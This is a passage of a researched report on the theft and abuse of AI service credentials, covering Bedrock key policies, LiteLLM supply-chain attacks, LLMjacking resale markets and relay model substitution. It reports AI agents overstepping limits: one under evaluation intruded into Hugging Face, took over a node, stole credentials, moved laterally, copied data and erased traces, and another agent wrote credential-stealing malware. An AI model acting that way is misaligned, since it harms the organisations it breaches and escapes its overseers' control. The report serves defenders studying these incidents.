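The policy behind these keys, AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess, has also changed since AWS introduced them. In December 2025 AWS opened a second route to Bedrock's models, called Bedrock Mantle, which accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API and has a separate set of permissions. Sonrai Security's *Cracks in the Bedrock* reports that AWS added some of these permissions to the policy at around the same time. Because AWS maintains the policy centrally, a change applies to every user who has it. A key created in the console in July could therefore work on the new route in December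 without any action by its owner.

### The organisation-wide rule that didn't apply

A company with many AWS accounts can set rules called *service control policies*, which limit what anyone in those accounts may do. If such a rule forbids an action, an account's own administrators can't allow it. A company might use one to stop its staff from running models it hasn't approved.

In January 2026 a researcher at Sonrai Security, which sells a product that partly relies on these rules, tested whether they worked on the new Bedrock route. The researcher used a rule to forbid every operation there, then tried to run a model in three ways. AWS refused a signed request and a request with a short-term key, but accepted one with a long-term key and ran the model. When the researcher put the same prohibition on the user the long-term key belonged to, AWS refused that request too. For long-term keys,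 AWS was evidently checking the user's own permissions but not the organisation's rules.

The gap covered all seven permissions that Sonrai Security tested on the new route, including the one that allows the use of API keys at all. Long-term keys would still have worked there even if a company had banned them. An employee who could create such a key, or a thief who stole one, could use it to run a forbidden model. Sonrai Security demonstrated this in its own test accounts and doesn't report that anyone else exploited it.

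AWS has fixed the problem. In a statement quoted by Sonrai Security, AWS says the gap existed from 4 December 2025 to 26 January 2026 and that it "did not identify any impacted customers". But according to Sonrai Security's timeline, full enforcement began on 29 January, and its researcher confirmed the fix on 5 February. Sonrai Security considers the issue relatively minor because few customers used long-term keys and few permissions were affected.

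### The case for simple keys

AWS told customers that it had introduced the keys "to simplify the getting started experience and accelerate generative AI development". The keys do simplify setup. Signing requests requires software that can calculate the signatures, whereas an API key is a single string that a developer can paste into a tool's settings, and many AI tools are designed to use one.

Simple keys may be safer for developers who, in a hurry, would otherwise paste a cloud access key into an unfamiliar tool, because a Bedrock key is usually less dangerous to lose. Wiz also points to the Bedrock key's limited reach, and notes that companies that had already banned the creation of AWS users had unknowingly banned new long-term Bedrock keys too.

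Replacing an established type of key can also cause compatibility problems. In a Google developer forum thread, users asked Google to restore the old type because their tools didn't accept auth keys. Google replied that AI Studio would now issue only auth keys, and asked for reports of incompatible tools. Problems like these might explain why the September deadline disappeared, but Google hasn't said so.

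Auth keys are more secure but can be harder to get, because creating one requires permission to create a service account, which an employer may not give to everyone. Google suggests that employees without this permission ask an administrator or, failing that, create a new project outside their organisation. If they create an outside project, the employer's administrators have no control over it or the key.

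Wiz was nevertheless surprised that AWS added long-term Bedrock keys, because long-lived credentials regularly cause security incidents for AWS customers. AWS itself recommends short-term keys where possible. These are as easy to send as long-term keys, but a person or program has to keep generating new ones. Simplicity therefore justifies a single-string key, and perhaps one that lasts through a few weeks of experiments, but not one that never expires or one that can delete guardrails when its owner only wanted to ask a model questions.

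### Why a key's permissions can change

Google's standard keys and Bedrock's long-term keys contain no list of what they permit. The service looks up the relevant settings every time someone uses a key. Those settings belong to the project at Google, and to the user and its policies at AWS. Changing them changes what every existing key that depends on them can do, including copies that the owner has forgotten or never knew about.

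Because Gemini checked each key's status at the time of the request, Google could fix the problem by blocking exposed keys from Gemini, without asking thousands of website owners to replace them and without breaking their maps. Google could not have restricted the old keys this way if each had carried a fixed list of permissions.

The disadvantage is that the person or company widening the settings often can't see which keys will be affected. At Larkfield, a data scientist who had never heard of the Maps key made the change. With Bedrock it was AWS, which could not know where its customers had put their keys or what they intended them to do. The Sonrai finding has a different cause, since the customer's settings were right but AWS failed to apply one of them. But that problem also began when AWS added a new route for existing keys.

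Restricting a key to named services prevents much of this, since enabling another service doesn't add it to the key's list. The restriction doesn't help when the provider adds new operations to a service already on the list, as AWS did with Bedrock.

For the same reason, a judgement that a leaked key is harmless can go out of date. When GitGuardian rates a leaked secret as low-impact, the rating describes what the secret could do at the time. Many leaked keys keep working for years, during which someone may enable another service. A security team that examined the key on Google's product page in February 2023 would have been right to leave it there.

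## Theft of credentials from compromised machines and platforms

Intruders also steal credentials from the machines that use them, including credentials that their owners never exposed. Once an intruder gets code running on one machine, the code can collect any credentials that the machine's programs use, and each of these may open another system that holds more credentials.

### What a worker holds

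A *worker* is a machine that runs jobs such as training a model or processing a dataset. Nobody is there to type a password or confirm a login on a phone, so the worker's programs need credentials they can read without human input. Some credentials are stored in *environment variables*, which are named values a program receives when it starts. Others are in files, because many tools save a credential at the first login so the user doesn't have to log in again.

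A machine rented from a cloud provider can also query the provider's *metadata service*, an internal address that supplies facts about the machine and temporary credentials for the role its owner gave it. The service requires no password, because a request from the machine itself counts as proof of identity. The credentials expire within hours, but code still on the machine can request new ones.

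Suppose a data scientist at Larkfield Mutual installs a tampered Python package in a notebook. The package's code runs with the same permissions as the rest of the notebook.

| Where the code looks | What it finds | What that opens |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Provider API key | The larger model that drafts replies |
| Saved login files | Model-hub write token | Every private repository the data scientist can read or change |
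| Metadata service | Temporary credentials of the notebook role | The claims letters, the model files and new training jobs |

A *gateway*, a program that receives all of a company's model requests and passes each one to the right provider, can hold far more keys than a notebook because it needs one for every provider the company uses. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway also available as a software library, has more than 95 million downloads a month, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a bug that, with some custom guardrails, copied request headers, including API keys in plain text, into spending logs and monitoring data. Anyone with access to the monitoring system could read the keys.

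*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that were reachable from the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no credential. A stranger could use such a gateway to run models at its owner's expense. Wiz's researchers also tested whether an intruder could go further and take over the machine.

Using Claude Code, the researchers found that someone logged in to the gateway could submit a custom guardrail containing code, which the gateway would run with full control of its machine. The code could then obtain cloud credentials. They also found that the gateway's connection for agent tools opened a valid session for anyone who presented a made-up token, and they confirmed this flaw on hundreds of gateways. The work shows what access was possible, and Shriki presents it as research rather than as a record of thefts.

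### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent went through a similar sequence inside Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset. Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets, and this one exploited two flaws in the software that loads them.

The disclosure described both flaws as ways to run code. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, gave a more precise account. As the security software company Elastic summarises it, one flaw exposed the worker's local files, including the secrets in its environment and its program's source code. The other let text in the dataset's configuration run as code. The agent could therefore read credentials from the worker before it could run anything there.

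Once its code was running, the agent took control of the *node*, the machine that the worker shared with other programs. A large platform runs many programs on each node and isolates them so that a fault in one doesn't affect the rest. Whoever controls the node can bypass that isolation and read the credentials of every program on it. The agent collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud account and for its *clusters*, the groups of nodes that run its services. It then used them to enter several internal clusters, an example of *lateral movement*, the use of access to one system to reach others.

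Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up remote control |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through clusters and the network |
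| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source-code systems |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, securing continued access, removing traces |

The total number of actions is a better measure of the agent's pace than of the damage, because the figure for 9 July includes actions from before the agent reached Hugging Face, and some of the later activity was a decoy. About two-thirds of the actions fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face appears to have detected the intrusion on the Monday at the earliest. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend alerts had been slower.

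The agent gained access to what Hugging Face called a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by the company's services. On 16 July the company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it said it had verified that its own published software was clean. Verifying that files are unchanged is stronger than finding no evidence of tampering, and it requires a trusted copy or record to compare against. On 21 July, according to Elastic, OpenAI identified the source of the intrusion as models it was evaluating, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

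Hugging Face fixed both flaws, rebuilt the nodes, and revoked and replaced the credentials it knew were affected. It also began replacing others as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens.

Hugging Face's investigation could have spread the stolen credentials further. The company wanted to use language models to analyse the log, which contained the agent's attack commands and references to credentials. It first tried hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines, which kept the credentials out of an outside company's systems. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have such a model ready before they need it.

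### Fake models

Individual users can also run an intruder's code by loading a model. A model repository may contain program files as well as weights, and common loading software will run those files if the user allows it. On 24 November 2026 a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a tuned version of Meta's Llama. The repository had no weights but contained a program that stole credentials.

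JFrog, a company that checks software for tampering, discovered the fake. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts JFrog's findings. The repository's configuration file directed the loading software to the thief's code, which ran before the software looked for any weights, so the attack didn't need a working model. The code sent what it stole to Hugging Face. Blocking traffic to unknown addresses would probably not have stopped this, because a company's staff need to reach Hugging Face for their work.

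Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had created it and posted that machine's secrets online. The secrets included an AI agent's API key and a database password, and they showed that the agent, called ARTEX and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had created the program. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published another model without weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning about it.

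Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had sent back data from anyone other than its operator. The accident shows that the program worked, at least on the machine where it ran.

### How thieves took over LiteLLM's releases

A tampered release of a package can reach its existing users through a routine update, while a fake model endangers only people who choose to load it. Intruders published tampered releases of LiteLLM twice in 2026, both times using credentials they had taken from the maintainers' systems.

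In March, LiteLLM's build system, which automatically tests and publishes new versions, ran a copy of the vulnerability scanner Trivy that attackers had tampered with. The build system picked up the tampered copy because it wasn't set to use a specific version of Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that every step of the build shared one environment. The scanner could therefore read the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which were stored in that environment's variables, even though it didn't need them.

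On 24 March the thieves used these credentials, taken from LiteLLM's maintainers, to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public store from which most developers install Python packages. The code in them searched each user's machine for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords, tokens for Kubernetes (software that manages clusters) and SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines. It then sent what it found to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's.

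PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) doesn't estimate how many people installed them, but says those at risk included anyone who had installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version, and anyone whose other software had installed it for them, as agent frameworks often do. Users of the official *Docker image*, which packages the gateway with everything it needs to run, were safe because the image specified exact versions of its components.

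In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) gave an outside estimate that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. These numbers are plausible even for a 40-minute window because build systems download packages around the clock, but they measure possible exposure, not how many credentials anyone later used. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, a separate attack in May produced a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package.

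*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the maintainers' account of the October attack, which began with an accidental leak. On 27 May, a configuration file in one of LiteLLM's public repositories exposed the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system for running coding agents. Staff soon removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it, and an intruder used it on 10 October.

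The platform stored a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The company had used the personal login token of its GitHub organisation's owner, which gave full control of every repository, although a service account with a narrow scope would have been enough. GitHub doesn't require a second factor from anyone using such a token, even for sensitive changes. The intruder copied the token from the platform.

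The intruder used the owner's access to add instructions to internal repositories that made the build system reveal its secrets, including two engineers' GitHub tokens and tokens for several internal systems. The intruder searched those systems for more credentials, mainly API keys for hosted models.

The intruder then tried to make LiteLLM's release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. Strict approval rules blocked the change, so the intruder used the owner's token to turn the rules off. Normally a release also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The intruder started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

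LiteLLM stated in its first report on the incident that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". Wang's analysis undermines the claim that the controls were independent, because the owner's token alone could have removed the approval rule. Wang believes that the intruder used the engineers' tokens only to attract less attention in the logs.

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build system and began replacing its stored publishing credentials with short-lived ones. Those changes make it harder to steal a publishing credential, but the October intruder didn't need one because LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published the malicious version. Its signature was therefore valid and gave users no warning.

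### What the October release collected and whom it reached

The October program took more than its predecessor. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), which draws on an analysis by the security firm SafeDep, reports that it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. It collected credentials from environment variables and files, along with passwords saved in the browser and tokens for AI programming tools. It also took the provider keys from a gateway's database and, on a cloud machine, requested the role's credentials from the metadata service. In the Larkfield notebook, it would have found everything in the table above.

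According to the maintainers, the malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, and they noticed it shortly before 13:00. It was gone from PyPI by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the maintainers had to wake the people who could remove them. Unlike in March, the official images were affected, including those labelled "latest", which many users download without choosing a version. Earlier versions and the private edition that LiteLLM supplies to enterprise customers were safe.

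*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the LiteLLM release. The number of organisations affected is probably much smaller, because one company's build system can download the same package many times. When the article appeared on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release. LiteLLM nevertheless told everyone who had installed it on an internet-connected computer to assume their credentials were stolen and to replace every password and key the computer could reach.

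### From one break-in to thousands of credentials

An intruder can also use a compromised machine to steal from other organisations. In September 2026 Google's threat intelligence group described such a case, which CyberInsider dates to the second quarter of the year. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the suspected motive was financial. The attacker broke into one organisation's cloud infrastructure, then built an automated system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for agents.

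The agents scanned for vulnerable systems and collected credentials from them. Without a person directing each step, they fixed their own errors and kept changing their network addresses, which makes scanning harder to block. Techzine reports that the system ran in the first victim's cloud and that the thousands of stolen credentials belonged to third parties. The first victim was therefore also paying for the machines used to attack the others.

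eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* quotes Google's description of "an agent-enabled mass credential harvesting campaign in under six hours". By CyberInsider's account, the six hours included building the system as well as launching it. The case comes from an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and so describes an actual theft rather than a laboratory test. The number of credentials stolen doesn't show how many still worked or what the thief did with them.

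Martin reports that about four and a half hours after the malicious October release of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials to find out which AI models each account could use. Wiz recognised this as a pattern in *LLMjacking*, which is running language models on someone else's account with stolen access. A user who learned of the theft when LiteLLM removed the last images would have had about two hours to replace every affected credential before those tests began.

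## Running models on the victim's account

The LiteLLM attacker tested stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models each account could use, which in effect showed what the credentials were worth. Hosted models are expensive, so stolen access to them can be sold. LLMjacking has become a trade in which some people steal access and others pool it and sell subscriptions. The subscribers may not know that their requests are billed to a stranger's account.

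### The first documented case

In 2024 the cloud security company Sysdig described an attack in which thieves used an old flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, to copy cloud credentials from a machine running an outdated version. They then tried to run Claude models through the owner's cloud account.

Sysdig also found the script that the thieves used to test credentials. It covered ten services, including Bedrock, OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and Google's Vertex AI. The script could check what a credential permitted and how much usage the owner's quotas allowed, without sending a real prompt to any model.

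The script's code referred to a *reverse proxy*, a program that takes requests from many users and forwards each one with a credential from a pool. A seller who runs one can give every customer the same address and keep the stolen credentials hidden. Sysdig concluded that the thieves meant to sell access because some requests in the attack carried that program's label. The label is good evidence that they were preparing to, although Sysdig didn't identify any buyers.

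Sysdig calculated that a theft like this could cost the owner more than $46,000 a day. Claude 2 cost an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens across input and output, and Bedrock's initial quota allowed 500,000 tokens a minute, or $8 worth, in each *region* (a group of data centres in one area). A thief who used the whole quota in four regions for 24 hours would run up a bill of $46,080 and leave no capacity in those regions for the owner's programs.

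In September of that year, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day, because newer models such as Claude 3 Opus cost two to three times as much. Both figures are worst cases that Sysdig calculated from prices and quotas. The thieves it watched that summer used their access much less steadily than those estimates assume. Sysdig counted a few hundred requests on most days, but 61,000 in three hours on 11 July and 15,000 on 24 July.

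In the first case, the thieves looked for models that the account could already use. Within months, Sysdig saw others enabling models themselves. Cloud customers often had to request access to a model before using it, but approval was usually quick, and Sysdig warned customers not to treat this step as a security measure. Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack*, reports a recent example from FortiGuard Labs in which intruders used an AWS administrator's leaked key to subscribe the account to paid models. A company that has never used a hosted model can therefore receive a large bill for one if thieves obtain a credential with enough permissions.

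### What people did with the access

Some thieves didn't check whether the stolen account recorded prompts, so Sysdig could read what they and their customers asked. About 95% of the content was role-play, in which the user talks to the model as if it were a fictional character, and most of it was sexual. English accounted for 80% of the prompts and Korean for 10%. These figures cover only the thieves who didn't check, since the proxy software that Sysdig found was designed to avoid AWS keys with recording turned on.

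Role-play conversations are long, so they use a lot of tokens. Some users also have reason to avoid a provider that would enforce its rules against them. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that criminals were using stolen cloud credentials to run and resell sexualised chat services, with prompts designed to get around the models' content filters. Researchers at Permiso Security found that some of the conversations involved the sexual exploitation of children. The company whose credential leaked was paying for those conversations, and the provider's records would have linked them to the company's account.

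Other users can't buy access legally. Amazon and other technology companies restricted their services in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. In prompts sent through one stolen AWS credential, Sysdig found Russian-language text about a student's final project, a chatbot that would show students their timetables and grades. Sysdig placed the user at a Russian university and believed the requests went through a bot hosted outside the country. The student may have thought the bot was an ordinary paid service. Sysdig says people banned by providers are another group of customers.

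A reseller also gives its customers anonymity. The provider sees the victim's account and the proxy's network address, but not who wrote the prompt. This is useful to anyone who wants to use a model to help with an attack. In *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026), John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group worries about "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks" run on stolen access. Sugue reports that some intruders did use victims' models for their own operations, though most of the detail Google has made public concerns resale.

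### The marketplace supplied by open servers

In December 2025 and January 2026, researchers followed a campaign that handled every step from finding access to selling it. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* calls it the first publicly documented campaign to systematically attack exposed model servers and sell the access.

According to Sysdig, the campaign had three stages. Automated scanners first looked for model servers and agent tools that anyone could reach from the internet. The operators then tested which models each server offered and how well it worked. Finally, a marketplace advertised on Telegram and Discord sold the access for PayPal and cryptocurrency payments. Red Sky Alliance, a threat-intelligence company, reports more than 35,000 attack sessions and says the marketplace offered models from over 30 providers. An attack session is one episode of contact with a target,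 so there could be far fewer victims than sessions, and many sessions may have failed.

This campaign shows that a market exists, but it is weaker evidence about stolen keys. Its targets were exposed or poorly protected servers, including development machines and APIs that required no credential. When such a server runs an open model, its owner loses processing time rather than receiving a bill for tokens. The loss is closer to that from a stolen key when the server is a gateway that holds its owner's provider keys, like the LiteLLM gateways that accepted a default master key.

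### What Google and Mandiant found in 2026

Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant published *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026. Mandiant had investigated several of these thefts that year at financial services, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

Mandiant's investigators found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at real companies. Two years earlier, Sysdig had only calculated that a thief could spend $100,000 a day. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Because companies don't hire Mandiant over losses of a few hundred dollars, these charges are unlikely to be typical.

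Google compares LLMjacking with *cryptojacking*, in which thieves use other people's computers to produce cryptocurrency. Cryptojacking drains a victim's resources gradually, but a thief with model access can run up a large bill within hours. Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking from now on.

Most of the intruders got in with a stolen or exposed cloud credential, such as a service account key, a GitHub token or a login session, rather than a key for a model. In one case an intruder used an employee's cloud credentials to create new access keys, which bypassed the second factor that a normal login would have required. Another group collected model keys from public GitHub repositories and tested them with requests too small to set off the owners' alarms.

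A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 entered one company's cloud through a misconfigured service account key, reached a model API from there and tried to create more keys. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the charges quickly passed $100,000. The group also set up a fake online application form for a club of AI users. The form sent visitors to the real website of a model service and told them to copy a block of data from it into the form. The data contained the visitor's active access token, so the group could use the account without a password or second factor.

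In several cases, according to Sugue, the intruders switched on model services that the victim had never used, and the charges appeared on the victim's bill. One intruder kept creating service accounts and deleting them soon after, which Google calls "burn and rotate". The same intruder watched the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing.

Many of the intruders went on to search code repositories, databases and access logs for more credentials. Some used permission to create tokens for other service accounts to gain broader access, then copied passwords and outside companies' API keys from the victim's secret stores. A sudden charge for AI models may be the first sign of a much wider intrusion. In that case, cancelling only the model key would not remove the intruder.

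### How resellers make money

Google noticed a division of labour between the groups that break into companies and "LLM Mixers", its name for the services that resell the access. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) gives the most detail about one of these services, Jet Night. Jet Night sold an unlimited plan, supposedly with access to the most advanced models, for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250.

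According to Markovic, one of the thieves who supplied Jet Night sent over half a million requests in under eight hours, and a single victim was charged nearly $1 million for the tokens. Jet Night would have to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much. Victims of LLMjacking can therefore lose far more than the thieves earn, and a reseller who pays nothing for tokens has little reason to limit their use.

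Google believes the service could profit at that price only by using stolen keys. The price alone doesn't prove this, since a flat-rate plan can be profitable if most subscribers use it lightly. The link to a particular victim's keys is much stronger evidence. Jet Night also told customers about several outages, which Google thinks happened when victims discovered the thefts and revoked the keys.

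A second operation used another company's quota to serve its own paying customers. The intruder registered a domain that resembled the name of one of the company's internal machines and sent the traffic through it. An employee who saw the domain in a log might well have taken it for the company's own.

Unit 42, the threat research and incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a similar trade in Chinese-language marketplaces, where sellers call their services "transfer stations". Customers buy the seller's own credits anonymously and spend them on several companies' models. Most of these services run on a few open-source proxy programs, which switch between the real credentials, convert requests to each provider's format and track each customer's spending.

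Transfer stations need a constant supply of cheap credentials because owners keep revoking them. According to Unit 42, some operators buy company developers' logins from criminals who specialise in stealing them. A developer's login may let the buyer create new keys, switch on models, remove spending limits and turn off usage alerts. Other operators take existing keys from code repositories, open file stores or tampered software packages. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* lists stolen login sessions as another source, and many sellers openly advertise them as stolen.

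Cheap access can also come from fraudulent free accounts rather than stolen credentials. Dekker (2026), in *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, found a seller offering Claude for six cents on the dollar and took apart a tool that could supply such a seller by creating large numbers of free AWS accounts. Each account comes with a small allowance for Kiro, Amazon's programming tool, which uses Claude. The account-creation tool forges the browser details that Amazon checks to keep out automated sign-ups, then combines the accounts behind a single proxy. Amazon, rather than a customer, bears the cost of the free usage.

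Sellers promote these accounts as suitable for *distillation*, collecting a model's answers to train another model. Unit 42 also warns that rival states could use transfer stations to train their own models more cheaply. Anthropic has reported distillation campaigns that used fraudulent accounts and resold access, according to Dekker. These reports don't show how much of the material came from victims' accounts.

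### How delay adds to the bill

The size of the bill depends on how fast the thief spends money and how long the spending lasts:

**loss = spending rate × (time to detect + time to revoke)**

In the Jet Night case, nearly $1 million over eight hours is about $35 a second, so every ten minutes of delay would have cost the victim about $21,000. At roughly 17 calls a second, the average call cost about $2, which is expensive but possible if each one contained a long document or a large amount of code.

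The result is approximate because the published accounts don't make clear whether the whole $1 million built up in those eight hours. If the thief spent some of it earlier or later, the average rate was lower. Antipov also describes the total as Google's estimate.

| Spending rate | Where the rate comes from | After 10 minutes | After 1 hour | After 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.53 a second | Sysdig's first worst-case estimate, $46,080 a day | $320 | $1,920 | $15,360 |
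| $1.16 a second | $100,000 a day, which charges in some of Google's cases exceeded | $690 | $4,170 | $33,300 |
| $35 a second | Nearly $1 million in eight hours | $21,000 | $125,000 | $1 million |

A company that checks its spending every morning could lose more than a million dollars at the highest rate in the table, though at the lowest rate it might lose a sum it can absorb.

Thieves can start spending almost immediately. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an experiment that placed decoy AWS credentials on machines meant to attract intruders. Over six days in August and September 2026, an automated operation stole 53 of them and tried each on Bedrock within ten seconds of the theft, using Amazon's cheapest model. The decoys could not run up a real bill, so the experiment measured only how soon a thief tests a credential. In actual incidents, Unit 42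 has seen a transfer station use exposed credentials within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before the victims stopped them.

The spending stops only when the intruder has no working credentials left. In a "burn and rotate" attack, the intruder may already have moved to another service account by the time the victim revokes the key in the log. The time to revoke must therefore include finding every key the intruder created, which can take much longer than revoking the first one.

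The spending rate depends mainly on which models the credential can use and on the account's quotas. Some providers cap spending from the start, as Anthropic does with the monthly limits in its usage tiers. But according to Unit 42, many do not limit how many tokens a customer can use, because a limit could interrupt the customer's work. They bill for total usage at the end of the billing period. This arrangement benefits thieves as well as customers whose products suddenly become popular.

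### Why alerts and spending caps can fail

A budget alert notifies the owner when spending passes a set amount, but it doesn't block requests. If it arrives at night and nobody reads it until morning, the thief keeps spending for hours. One owner of a stolen Gemini key faced a bill of $82,314. At the rate of the Jet Night attack, a thief would spend that much in about 40 minutes.

A spending cap should work better because it cuts off requests without waiting for the owner, but it can act only on usage that the billing system has already counted. Suppose Larkfield Mutual sets a $1,000 cap on the account that drafts its replies, and the provider's count is ten minutes behind. A thief spending $35 a second would reach the cap in under half a minute, but could spend another $21,000 before the provider stopped the requests. Larkfield's bill would be about 22 times the cap, though still far lower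 than after an eight-hour theft.

Alerts and caps can also fail because the thief changes them. An ordinary API key normally doesn't give the thief permission to do this, but a developer's account may.

### Who pays

Victims usually have to argue for a refund. AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in the company's catalogue of attack techniques, explains that a thief can sell access to Bedrock's models while the account holder "would be responsible for paying the usage charges". Unit 42 finds that victims have very little recourse to recover the money and warns that such a bill could bankrupt a small business. Google and Unit 42 report total charges, which would overstate victims' final losses if providers later cancelled any of those charges.

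Providers have a reasonable argument for charging the account holder. They supplied the computing, and the requests carried a valid credential that only the customer could protect. Refunding every reported theft would also attract false claims, because a thief's requests can look the same as the owner's. Customers who expected a refund might take less care with their keys.

The owner can answer that the provider controls much of the loss formula. It chooses the default limits, decides how quickly usage appears on the billing page, and can see a sudden change in spending before the customer does. If an account that normally spends a few hundred dollars a month starts spending that much every ten seconds, the provider can tell that something is probably wrong without knowing who is sending the requests, and it could pause the account and ask the customer.

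The facts of each theft should affect who pays. An owner who left an administrator's key in a public repository and set no limit has a weak case against paying. Someone who published a Google Maps key on Google's own advice and was later billed for Gemini has a much stronger one, especially since Google later treated the extra access as a flaw. Most thefts probably fall between these two, because the customer made a mistake and the provider's default settings made it far more expensive.

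### What the buyers receive

A customer who pays a reseller for a particular model can't easily tell which model they are getting. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 *relays*, services that pass customers' requests on to model providers. Each relay offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and ten charged the same or more.

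The study doesn't establish where any of the relays got their access, and some may be legitimate. The researchers chose services with English-language sites that accepted a credit card or PayPal, which excluded those that took only cryptocurrency. Sellers of stolen access are probably more common among the excluded services, although the marketplace in Operation Bizarre Bazaar did accept PayPal. The results therefore show what can go wrong with relays in general but don't measure the quality of stolen access.

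To check the models, the researchers wrote factual questions that the official model answered correctly and several cheaper models got wrong. They sent the same questions to the relays and to the official services, and flagged a relay if its answers differed from the official ones by more than their statistical test allowed. They flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others for at least one model.

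This pattern fits the suspicion that cheap relays sometimes substitute a cheaper model, but the evidence is limited. With so few relays, a difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time even if price made no difference. A relay can also give worse answers from the right model if it changes the customer's instructions or settings, or reuses stored answers. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag. Six relays failed both times, so a temporary fault is less likely to explain their results.

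Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues could check their account balances at six relays, and each had charged exactly its advertised price for the tokens it reported. One of the six had reported extra tokens and charged for them. A customer who checked only the price per token would have thought that relay's bill was correct. The researchers could not tell whether the relay had added hidden text to each request or inflated the count.

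Relays can also interfere with AI agents. An agent acts on *tool calls*, instructions from the model to run a program or use an outside service. In the first round, four relays returned tool calls that the request had forbidden, which could cause an agent to do something its owner had ruled out. None did so in the second round. The researchers also looked for harmful additions in 3,332 answers to ordinary requests about code and software set-up, and confirmed none.

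That last result is reassuring only for simple requests. A dishonest relay operator could wait for a long conversation, or one that contains credentials, before changing anything. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study that did find malicious changes by relays used by agents. Operators can also read everything that passes through their relays, and Unit 42 warns that they may search customers' sessions for sensitive data. A developer who sends code containing an API key through a relay may therefore be giving its operator another account to sell.

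## Copying private models, datasets and prompts

When a thief runs models on someone else's account, the owner eventually sees the bill. Copying files adds almost nothing to the bill and leaves the originals in place, so the only sign may be a line in an access log. The damage can also last much longer, because canceling a stolen key doesn't recover the copied files.

### What read access yields

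| Stored material | Credential that usually opens it | What the thief gets |
|---|---|---|
| Files uploaded to a model API | Provider API key | The files themselves, or a model's answers about them |
| Cached context | Provider API key | Answers based on the cached text, until the cache expires |
| Conversations stored by the provider | Provider API key or login session | Users' questions, the model's answers and often the system prompt |
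| Prompt logs in the customer's cloud account | Cloud access key | The same material, often covering a longer period |
| Fine-tuning data | Provider API key, cloud access key or model-hub token | The training examples |
| Weights in a model hub or storage bucket | Model-hub token or cloud access key | A working copy of the model |

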